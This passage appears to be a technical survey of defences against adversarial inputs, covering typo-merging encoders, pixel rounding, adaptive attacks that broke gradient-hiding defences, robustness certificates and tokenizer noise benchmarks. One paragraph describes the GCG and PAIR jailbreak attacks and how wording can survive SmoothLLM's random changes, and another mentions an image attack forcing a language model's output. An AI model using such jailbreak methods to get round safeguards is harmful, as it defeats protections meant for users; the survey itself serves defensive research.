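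Jones and colleagues want an encoder with two properties. Stability means that all the typos of a word map to few codes, ideally one. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can still perform its task. The two properties conflict because different words can have the same typo.

If a vocabulary contains only "got", "great", "groat" (an old English coin) and "river", the string "goat" could be a typo of "got" or of "groat". Changing one letter turns "great" into "groat", so those two words share a typo as well. An encoding can rule out every single-typo attack only if words that share a typo also share a code. "Got" and "great" must therefore both have the same code as "groat", even though no string is a typo of both "got" and "great". Jones and colleagues call this a connected-component encoding, because it links words that share a typo and gives each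 linked group a single code.

Their alternative, agglomerative clustering, tolerates some instability. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merge that most reduces a weighted sum of a stability penalty and a fidelity penalty, stopping when no merge reduces it. The stability penalty is the number of codes an attacker can reach from a word, averaged over words in proportion to how often they occur. The fidelity penalty for a cluster works out to W(1 − Σpᵢ²), where W is the share of all text that its words make up and pᵢ is each word's share within the cluster. It is small when one word accounts for most of the cluster's occurrences. In the example below, "got" makes up 60% of the text, "great" 29%, "groat" 1% and "river" 10%, and the penalties are weighted as Jones and colleagues weighted them, 0.7 for stability and 0.3 for fidelity.

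| Words merged | Stability cost | Fidelity cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.31 | 0 | 0.92 |
| great, groat | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| great, groat, got | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The algorithm stops at the middle row. It gives an ambiguous typo the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it, so "goat" gets the same code as "got". An attacker can then change the code only of sentences that contain "groat", which are rare.

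Jones and colleagues clustered 100,000 words in this way and tested the result on six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| System | No typos | Worst-case typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | at most 6.6 |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | at most 35.3 |
| Connected-component encoding, then BERT | 72.7 | 70.0 |
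| Agglomerative encoding, then BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The "at most" figures come from a search that tried only a tiny fraction of the variants, so a stronger attack would probably lower them. For the two encodings, the researchers could check nearly every code an attacker could reach, and they counted the few sentences with too many codes as failures. With agglomerative clusters, 66% of the film reviews had exactly one reachable code, as did 25% of the examples in the least stable task. This closes the attack class in the strict sense for those examples and only narrows it for the others. The typo corrector also merges inputs, but it sometimes picks the wrong word, and an attacker can search for typos that cause these errors.

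The agglomerative encoding lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 percentage points, and its guarantee covers only attacks within the attack class, which excludes two typos in one word and a changed first letter.

### Rounding pixels

The same construction can be applied to images. Pixel discretisation replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in a short list, called the codebook, before the image reaches the network. Its effect is easy to analyse because, unlike a discrete image tokenizer, it has no deep network before the rounding step.

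Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, proved that rounding each pixel to the nearest codebook colour undoes a bounded attack on images with well-separated colours. Suppose an image has a few true colours at least Γ apart, each pixel lies within Γ/8 of its true colour, and each codebook colour is within ν of a true one, where Γ is more than 16ν. If the attacker moves every pixel by up to 5ν, each pixel is still at most Γ/8 + 5ν + ν from the codebook colour that matches its true colour. That distance is less than Γ/2, and every other codebook colour is more than Γ/2 away. Rounding therefore gives the same image with or without the attack, and the network only has to tolerate codebook colours that are off by up to ν.

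MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, comes close to this ideal because nearly all its pixels are almost black or almost white. Chen and colleagues used a codebook of two shades and listed the shades an attacker could force at each pixel. To prove that an image would be classified correctly under any such attack, they ran the network on every combination of those shades. They proved this for 96.4% of test images when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.2 the proven share fell to 25.0%, mainly because the remaining images had too many combinations to check.

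The roughly 4 million distinct colours in CIFAR-10 photographs form no clear clusters, so any codebook has to sacrifice either accuracy or resistance to small changes. With two colours, a network retrained on the rounded images classified only 68.5% of unaltered photographs correctly. With 300 colours it reached 94.4%, but the colours were then so close together that a small change could push many pixels from one to another. In the median MNIST image, an attacker could flip only 47 of the 784 pixels, giving about 2⁴⁷ possible codes, compared with about 300²⁷⁶ for the median CIFAR-10 photograph.

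A huge number of reachable codes doesn't prove that one of them causes an error. Chen and colleagues argue that with so many codes, some probably do, because ordinary networks have errors very close to almost every image. Their argument therefore applies to rounding in front of a fragile network, and adaptive attacks did break such defences on photographs. A network that was already robust could classify many codes correctly, but it would hardly need the rounding.

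Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, objected that the colours of one image may be well separated even if those of the whole collection are not. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. They proved this for a version of MNIST in which each digit is drawn in two greys, which can be any pair at least w apart. Their encoder finds the darkest and lightest pixels in the image and splits the rest at the midpoint. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can raise a dark pixel by ε and lower the midpoint by ε, so the two groups stay intact as long as 2ε is less than w/2. With any fixed codebook, by contrast, some image in the collection has a grey so close to a boundary that changing pixels by one level splits a group.

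On real photographs, the attacker can influence the codebook by changing the pixels that determine it, so the proof no longer applies. Feng and colleagues added blurring and adversarial training, and robust accuracy on aerial photographs reached 53.3%, compared with 43.9% for adversarial training alone. This is evidence that the combined defense narrows the class of attacks that succeed, but it was tested only against particular attacks.

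### When merged inputs differ in meaning

Merging inputs assumes that the model should give them the same answer. Swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual", which Jones and colleagues count as a single typo. An encoder that blocks every attack they allow must give both words the same code, so the model can't distinguish a study that found a causal link from one that found a casual link. If the words keep separate codes, an attacker can still use the swap.

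Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how an attacker can exploit excessive merging. In an invariance attack, the altered input has a new correct answer, but the model keeps giving the old one. One of their targets was an MNIST classifier proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly, even if an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.4. They edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these digits, and on 63% of 100 digits altered by an automated method.

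The proof was mathematically correct, but its definition of a correct answer kept the original label even after the digit had visibly changed. Classifiers trained to withstand larger pixel changes generally agreed with people less often on these edited digits, and all the robust ones did worse than an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues ran the experiment only on MNIST because no other image dataset had classifiers robust enough to show the effect clearly.

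A better definition of "small change" would help, but they also proved that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If a measure of distance always placed an image nearer to images with the same correct label than to any others, anyone could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Similarly, an encoder that merged exactly the inputs with the same correct answer would already have solved the task, and it would suit only that task. As Jones and colleagues point out, 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell whether a number is even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by 3.

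### Certificates for edited text

If the encoder keeps inputs distinct, a guarantee has to come from the model. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) obtained one for inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Their classifier reads characters one at a time, and its encoder discards only capitalization. From the network's weights, they compute a limit G on how much one edit can change the gap between the scores of two answers. If the top answer leads by m, an attacker needs at least m/G edits to overturn it.

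On a collection of news articles sorted by topic, this proved that 38.8% of the classifier's answers were correct and safe against any single edit, and 13.9% against any two. Testing every possible single edit showed that 62.1% were safe against one, so the proof misses many robust answers. Limiting G also lowers accuracy. On film reviews, a small network of the same design scored 87.2% without the limit and 66.6% with it.

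Abad Rocamora and colleagues name tokenizers as one obstacle to extending the method to modern language models, because nobody had a usable limit on how much one edited character can change a token sequence. Nidhögg has since proved that, for merge tables like GPT-2's, one edit changes at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 tokens, where m is the number of merges. For GPT-2's 50,000 merges, this general bound is more than a billion tokens, which is far too loose for a certificate, although the true limit for GPT-2 may be much smaller.

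Counting edits in tokens avoids the problem but gives a different guarantee. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies RoBERTa, a language model from Meta, by classifying thousands of copies of a text with randomly chosen tokens deleted and taking the most common answer. If each copy loses 90% of its tokens, a token that an attacker has replaced survives in about 10% of the copies, so it can shift the vote by at most 10 percentage points. An answer with more than 60% support is therefore safe from one such replacement. Random deletion works as a statistical many-to-one encoder, since it often leaves the same tokens from the original and the altered text.

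AdaptDel deletes more from longer texts, which can lose more words and still be classified correctly, and this raised the average number of certified edits by over 50% compared with earlier methods. But swapping one letter in "penguin" for a Cyrillic one can turn a single token into several, so a text certified against three token edits isn't necessarily safe against three changed letters. The certificate also depends on random sampling, so it holds with high probability, not certainty.

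Thousands of runs per input take a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of them with a faster test calibrated on sample inputs. In their main image experiment, the certification step needed one run instead of 1,950 and approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full method. The test needs fewer runs because its guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of inputs will receive approval after an attack has changed the model's answer. This guarantee applies to the average over inputs drawn from the same source as the samples, not to any particular input, so an attacker who can choose which texts to tamper with may concentrate on the vulnerable ones.

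The available guarantee against jailbreaks is weaker still. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) provides a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. The certificate relies on a curve fitted to an attack's measured success rate as the defence changes more characters. The rate falls quickly for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request. It falls more slowly for PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, and it levels off at a higher value. A curve fitted to one attack gives no assurance against another, and an attacker who knows about the defence can choose wording that survives the random changes.

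## Image classifiers with re-encoded inputs under adaptive attack

Rounding pixels provably blocks small changes only when an image has a few well-separated colours. For photographs, the evidence comes from attacks. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly proposed new pixel encodings and reported high accuracy under attack, and others have then tested the same systems with attacks designed for the encoding. The set of allowed changes stayed nearly the same, usually at most 8/255 per pixel, but attackers improved their methods of searching it.

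### Encodings that hid the gradient

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, transformed photographs before they reached the classifier. Bit-depth reduction rounded each colour value from 256 levels to 8, and JPEG compression discarded fine detail. Total variation minimisation kept a random half of the pixel values and built the smoothest picture consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilt each picture from a library of a million small patches cut from clean photographs, so no pixel that the attacker had altered reached the classifier directly.

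Networks trained on quilted images resisted 80 to 90% of attacks built on an ordinary network. If the attacker had the retrained network but didn't know about the transformation, the better defences still classified up to half the images correctly, but bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak even then. Guo and colleagues attributed the success of quilting and total variation minimisation to both being random and neither having a usable gradient. They considered this an advantage over adversarial training, which leaves the gradient available to attackers.

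Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With adversarial training added, they reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known, up from a previous best of 50.00%.

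White-box attackers usually alter an image in many small steps. At each step, they use the gradient to decide which way to move each pixel, then pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit. A thermometer code hinders this method because it stays constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Harmful changes are still possible, but the attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. For example, a pixel at 0.68 that gains 8/255 passes 0.7 and flips the seventh digit of its code from 0 to 1.

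Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a general way to attack models whose encoders have no useful gradient. They ran the image through the real encoder to get the model's output, but computed the gradient with a smoother function in its place. For thermometer coding, they replaced each sudden jump with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction barely change the image, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the encoder had done nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. The attack needs the real encoder in the forward calculation, because using the substitute in both directions made it far weaker or useless. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

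Thermometer coding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack, but 0% under a new attack by Athalye and colleagues. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network that received ordinary pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy with the strongest image transformation fell from over 60% to 0%, although quilting may do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works. Of nine defences accepted at one conference that year, seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

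In the original results, attacks built on a different network cut the adversarially trained thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack cut it only to 80%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack must have been failing for lack of a good gradient. Another sign of this problem is an attack that does no better when it is allowed larger perturbations.

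That second sign appears in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019), published after these warnings. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with four levels per colour and reported about 79% accuracy under attack, close to the 82% on unaltered images. Accuracy was almost the same whether the attack could shift each colour value by 8/255 or 16/255. Four levels are 64 steps apart, so a shift of 8 steps should push about one value in eight across a boundary, and a shift of 16 about one in four. The larger attack could therefore alter twice as much of the encoded picture, but this apparently gave the attacker no advantage. They used only a one-step attack, so their result is weak evidence about worst-case robustness.

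Some re-encodings did better under a more careful test. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, used smooth approximations to attack several defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy was 2.3% with no defence, 3.4% with bit-depth reduction and 4.5% with JPEG compression. It was 29.4% with their own encoder, which adds random noise and then replaces each pixel with one of five colours drawn from the same picture. Noise alone gave 11.4%, and rounding without noise left very little accuracy even at 1/255.

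The attack took only ten steps, however, so a longer one might have found more errors. Zhang and Liang also proved a guarantee for their encoder, but on ImageNet it was informative only for changes smaller than a tenth of one pixel step, which are too small to store in an image with 256 whole-number levels.

### Several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses an encoder based on the small involuntary movements of the eye. The encoder makes copies of a 32-by-32 photograph at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, enlarges the smaller ones to full size and stacks them all, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also adds noise to each copy and randomly shifts its position, contrast and colour. A successful attack has to work at several resolutions and despite the random changes.

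The defence also combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers. When an attack changes the final output for a picture of a dog to "car", the earlier layers often still predict "dog". A rule called CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or another ranked score for each class instead of the average.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their model with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Without adversarial training, the model reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. When they optimised images against the model, the changes resembled the target class instead of noise, which they took as a further sign of robustness.

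Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They altered the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time. The random changes and CrossMax had made the model's error vary so erratically with the pixels that the gradient was a poor guide.

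They then trained the defence with its designers' code and added improvements to the attack one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients also averaged over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
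| More steps, more averaging and a different measure of error | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from building the attack on a model without CrossMax and transferring it to the full model. All these techniques already existed. The figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several percentage points, but the gap between AutoAttack and the final attack is much too large to be due to chance.

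The attackers made a serious error of their own in the first version of their evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero. Their code ran up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change could reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. The results in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, which would catch such an error.

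Fort attacked a larger version of the defence within the proper limit, and it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He called the figure preliminary, and a better attack could lower it. He also questioned whether every successful attack should count as an error. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model did. If a change alters what people see, the old label may be wrong, as with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand. But two pictures can't show that this explains the whole fall in accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes resembled anything recognisable.

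The corrected results still show some robustness, but they can't establish how much of it comes from the stacked resolutions, because the attacks targeted the resolutions, noise and intermediate layers together.

### Rounding after a deep network

In a discrete image tokenizer, the rounding comes after a deep network. Suppose the network produces a vector h whose nearest codebook entry is e_a. The code switches to another entry e_b when h crosses the plane halfway between them. The distance from h to that plane is

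m = (‖h − e_b‖² − ‖h − e_a‖²) / (2‖e_a − e_b‖).

A pixel change can switch the code from e_a to e_b only if the network turns it into a shift in h of at least m. When h is almost as close to e_b as to e_a, m is close to zero.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked these vectors without using labels. They searched for the pixel change δ, within the limit, that maximises Σᵢ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², the sum of the squared distances that the image's vectors move. On three classifiers built from different tokenizers, this attack was often nearly as damaging as one that used the correct labels and the whole classifier. It was weaker mainly when the limit was very small.

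The attack targets distance because changing the codes isn't enough by itself to cause an error. Even attacks that failed to cause one changed, on average, 125 or 126 of the 128 codes that the tokenizer TiTok assigns to an image. They presumably failed because the new codes were close in meaning to the originals. Comparing codes before and after an attack is therefore a poor measure of harm, although it can prove that nothing has changed.

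For their main results, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked each system end to end and computed gradients as if the rounding step weren't there, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with JPEG. One system was UniTok, a tokenizer whose output can classify images by matching them to written labels. Its average accuracy on three image collections fell from 84.1% to 0.0% under an attack limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The other was FuseLIP, which uses TiTok's tokens to represent images and text together. Its average on two classification and two retrieval tasks fell from 77.3% to 4.0%.

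They then trained the tokenizers to resist the attack, which required no labels. For each training image, they searched for the change that moved the vectors furthest, then adjusted the network so that the altered image produced nearly the same vectors as the original image produced before training. They adjusted only the network that comes before the rounding, leaving the codebook and everything after it fixed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for different limits on the image changes used in training.

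| Training limit | UniTok, no attack | UniTok, 2/255 | UniTok, 4/255 | FuseLIP, no attack | FuseLIP, 2/255 | FuseLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 74.6 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 40.6 |

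Training at 8/255 restored UniTok's average accuracy under attack at 2/255 to 65.1%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 6.3 percentage points. Under the same attack, this version scored 91.5% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet but only 40.3% on the full ImageNet, where accuracy without an attack fell from 67.3% to 58.3%. UniTok did worse on every average when trained at 16/255 than at 12/255.

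The new tokenizer also protected a language model that takes images through UniTok, without retraining the language model. With the original tokenizer, an attack at 2/255 reduced the model's average accuracy on questions about pictures from 66.9% to 10.0%. With the tokenizer trained at 8/255, accuracy was 59.1% without an attack and 47.1% under attack. The new tokenizer also blocked examples of an attack that had made the language model output a sentence the attacker chose.

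Training the tokenizer and a classifier together gave stronger protection on one task but damaged performance on others. On the ten-class subset, accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 79.4% with joint training and 64.4% when only the tokenizer's network was trained. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the jointly trained tokenizer into FuseLIP, accuracy on one retrieval task with unaltered images fell from 71.8% to 15.2%, compared with 60.4% when only the tokenizer's network was trained. They attribute the damage to overfitting, but joint training had also changed the codebook, so the codes FuseLIP received no longer had the meanings it had learned.

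All of these tests limited the change to each pixel, as the training did. Athalye and colleagues had already noted that this kind of training gives little protection against attacks whose limit is defined differently. The study therefore shows that the class of attacks narrowed, but not whether the vulnerability moved to other kinds of image change.

### Was it the encoding or the training?

Researchers can separate the effects of the new encoding and adversarial training by training networks with and without each, then attacking all four combinations. Chen and colleagues did this for bit-depth reduction. They retrained the networks on rounded images and attacked through the rounding step by approximating it with a smooth function. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

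| Images and largest change | Training | 256 levels | 8 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 of the pixel range | ordinary | 0.0 | not tested | 80.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 of the pixel range | adversarial | 92.7 | not tested | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 4.2 | 28.1 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 45.5 | 46.9 | 38.3 |

On MNIST's handwritten digits, rounding pixels to black or white provided most of the robustness without adversarial training. But these results are against one attack, and at this limit Chen and colleagues could prove only 4.3% of the digits safe.

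On CIFAR-10 photographs, rounding helped the ordinarily trained network against small changes, but rounding to two levels reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.0% to 80.4%. With adversarial training and a limit on changes four times as large, rounding to eight levels added only 1.4 percentage points, and rounding to two levels subtracted 7.2. The small gain may not come from the encoding, because only the networks for rounded images received extra training. These results make Panda and colleagues' 79% at 8/255 without adversarial training look even less plausible, although their network was different.

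Thermometer coding shows how an encoding can spoil this comparison. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate its examples, and an encoding that hides the gradient from an attacker also hides it from the developer. Buckman and colleagues trained against an attack that worked poorly on their encoding. According to Athalye and colleagues, this is why the model ended up less robust than one trained on ordinary pixels. A fair test therefore needs a strong attack during both training and evaluation.

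Weak attacks can also mislead readers about which component makes a defence robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that adversarial training added only 3 to 6 percentage points to the robustness of their multi-resolution defence, but they measured this with AutoAttack, which greatly overstated the robustness of the version without adversarial training. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the encoding and the combined layers provided nearly all the robustness. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained version because its designers had not released it.

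The tokenizer study gives a clearer answer to half of the question. Adversarial training raised accuracy at 2/255 from 0.0% to 65.1% without changing UniTok's codebook or anything that used its codes. Discrete codes alone had provided no measurable protection, so the improvement must have come from the training. In the earlier notation, the training changed φ but not g, which shows that a better encoder can narrow an attack class even when its output keeps the same form.

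Rounding may still help once the network before it is robust, because the small shifts that remain often leave the codes unchanged. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the codes became stable after training. However, they did not train a matching encoder without the rounding step on the same images, so they could not measure how much rounding helped.

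## Text models compared under misspellings, lookalike letters and other noise

A typo disrupts a word's split into subwords more than it changes the sequence of characters or bytes, so models that read characters or bytes should be less sensitive to typos. Experiments only partly support this, and most of them test accidental noise rather than attacks.

### An early warning from translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk gave misspelled French, German and Czech to systems that translate into English, including some that build their input from characters. Some misspellings came from collections of real mistakes. Others were made artificially, for example by swapping two letters in a word or putting all its letters in random order. Translation quality fell sharply for the character-based systems as well as for one that used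 subwords.

Training on misspelled text helped, but a system trained on one kind of artificial noise usually performed well only on that kind, and artificial noise prepared systems poorly for real mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk also tried representing each word by the average of its letters' vectors. An average ignores order, so this many-to-one encoder is immune to scrambling, but it also gives "form" and "from" the same representation and offers no protection against a wrong letter.

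### Fourteen tokenizers under the same conditions

The translation systems differed in more than their input units. Altıntaş and colleagues removed most such differences by training fourteen models that were alike except for the tokenizer. Their test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, such as how many days there are in a week. Native speakers altered these questions by hand. With further sets on arithmetic and science, the test has nearly 5,000 items.

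The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy, (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered text) / clean accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20. The table shows clean accuracy and the drops for six of the fourteen models, along with the mean of all fourteen. "Noise" covers typing slips, scanning errors, missing characters and similar damage.

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Noise in other languages | Styled Unicode | Average drop |
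|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 86% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 84% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 85% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all fourteen | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

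TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with 32,000 entries learned only from English, has the smallest average drop. It looks ahead before choosing a split, and it limits how many ways the same word can appear. For example, many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats the two alike. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its result.

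TokenMonster's model also had the lowest clean accuracy, so it had less accuracy to lose. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on altered questions. The estimates for all fourteen models fall between about 62% and 67%, with TokenMonster at 63% and Tekken, which had the largest drop, at 62%. This method is crude because the two averages weight the questions differently, but it suggests that the choice of tokenizer affects accuracy on noisy text much less than the drops imply.

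### Where bytes help and where they don't

ByT5's tokenizer did best on English spelling and grammar, with a drop of 0.04, followed closely by Comma, a BPE tokenizer, with 0.05. It was about average on English noise. Its drop was 0.17 for typos such as "doctro" for "doctor", against a mean of 0.15, and it was also slightly worse than average on keyboard slips and scanning errors. Its advantage on noise was larger in the other languages, where subword tokenizers already tend to break words into more pieces.

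Some errors have little to do with how a tokenizer splits a word. Changing "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days made six of the fourteen models answer incorrectly, even though both are common words with their own tokens. Because "weak" is a real word, a model that takes letters as input still has to work out that the writer meant "week".

Swapping English letters for lookalikes from other scripts caused a drop of 0.06 with ByT5 and 0.11 on average. The largest drop was 0.28, with the tokenizer of the multilingual model Aya. Two subword tokenizers, XGLM and Phi-3, had drops of only 0.03. But the English part of the test has only about 28 questions per type of change, so the gap between 0.03 and 0.06 is roughly one question.

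Byte-level input did less well against invisible characters. Inserting zero-width characters into Farsi questions lowered ByT5's score by 0.32, compared with a mean drop of 0.24. ByT5 keeps all three bytes of each inserted character. mBERT's tokenizer removes or normalises these characters, and its score fell by 0.09. Farsi uses some zero-width characters to control how letters join, so deleting them all can discard information.

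Styled Unicode, such as circled or full-width letters, sharply reduced performance with nearly every tokenizer. XGLM was the exception because it applies NFKC normalisation. On the styles that NFKC is meant to undo, XGLM's performance dropped by 0.09, compared with 0.58 for ByT5. The remaining loss may come partly from parenthesised letters such as ⒜, which NFKC converts to "(a)" instead of "a".

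Normalisation did not make XGLM resistant to odd formatting in general. On a second group of changes, most of which NFKC leaves alone, XGLM had the largest average drop of any model, 0.53 against a mean of 0.45. Upside-down text reduced its accuracy by 87%. Byte-level input didn't help much either. Putting a space between all the letters caused a drop of 0.69 for ByT5, compared with an average of 0.64, because the spaces separate the bytes of each word.

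### How much of this comes from the tokenizer?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or the amount of training does, but their results give mixed support for this.

Among models trained with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the average drop barely changed with size. It was 0.26 at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion. However, the drop on English noise shrank from 0.20 to 0.09, and on noise in other languages from 0.26 to 0.14. A larger model therefore helped most with the typing and scanning errors that smaller input units are supposed to handle.

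Training the 1-billion-parameter model from three different sets of starting values gave average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers have average drops between 0.22 and 0.27, so chance could explain much of the difference among them. The exception is TokenMonster, whose average drop of 0.17 is clearly smaller.

The fixed token budget makes ByT5 especially hard to judge, because its model was trained on less than a quarter as much text as the one with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer. The researchers retrained only the Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Comma and Qwen-3 models on equal amounts of text, so the experiment doesn't show how ByT5 would have done with as much text as the others. Comma's average drop was 0.22 and the others' 0.26 before retraining, but all four were between 0.23 and 0.25 afterwards. Comma lost its lead, though overall robustness stayed about the same, as the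 researchers emphasise.

Commercially developed models with the same tokenizers provide stronger evidence that training matters. In the controlled experiment, the models with the Qwen-3 and Gemma-2 tokenizers each had an average drop of 0.26. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.11, and Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model had 0.13. Both lost almost nothing on English noise. They are larger than the experiment's models and had far more training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training. Still, both improvements came without changing the tokenizer, and each is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers.

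Altıntaş and colleagues also tried changing the representation without retraining the model, using an existing method that calculates the probability of each next byte from a token-based model's probabilities. On their Gemma-2 model, this reduced the average drop from 0.26 to 0.17, equal to TokenMonster's, but clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. By the same rough multiplication as before, accuracy on altered questions would also have fallen, from about 64% to 54%.

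This result shows that a poor model can appear robust when robustness is measured by relative drop. A model that guesses among four answers gets 25% right whether or not the question contains a typo. Of twenty outside models in the main comparison, the one with the smallest average drop, 0.09, answered only half of the unaltered questions correctly.

### Two ways of grouping bytes

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) of Pagnoni and colleagues starts a new patch where a small language model's uncertainty about the next byte is high. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead starts a patch where this uncertainty rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. A typo usually makes the following letters harder to predict, so this rule would probably split a misspelled word into more patches, which takes more computation.

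BLT needs a separate model to choose its boundaries. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns them together with everything else. A small network first turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it. A router then compares neighbouring vectors and calculates

p_t = ½(1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1})),

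where q_t and k_{t−1} are learned transformations of the current and previous vectors. If the two point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and p_t is 0. If they are perpendicular, p_t is 0.5, and H-Net starts a new chunk whenever p_t is at least that high. Only the vectors at the start of chunks go on to the main network, which contains most of the parameters.

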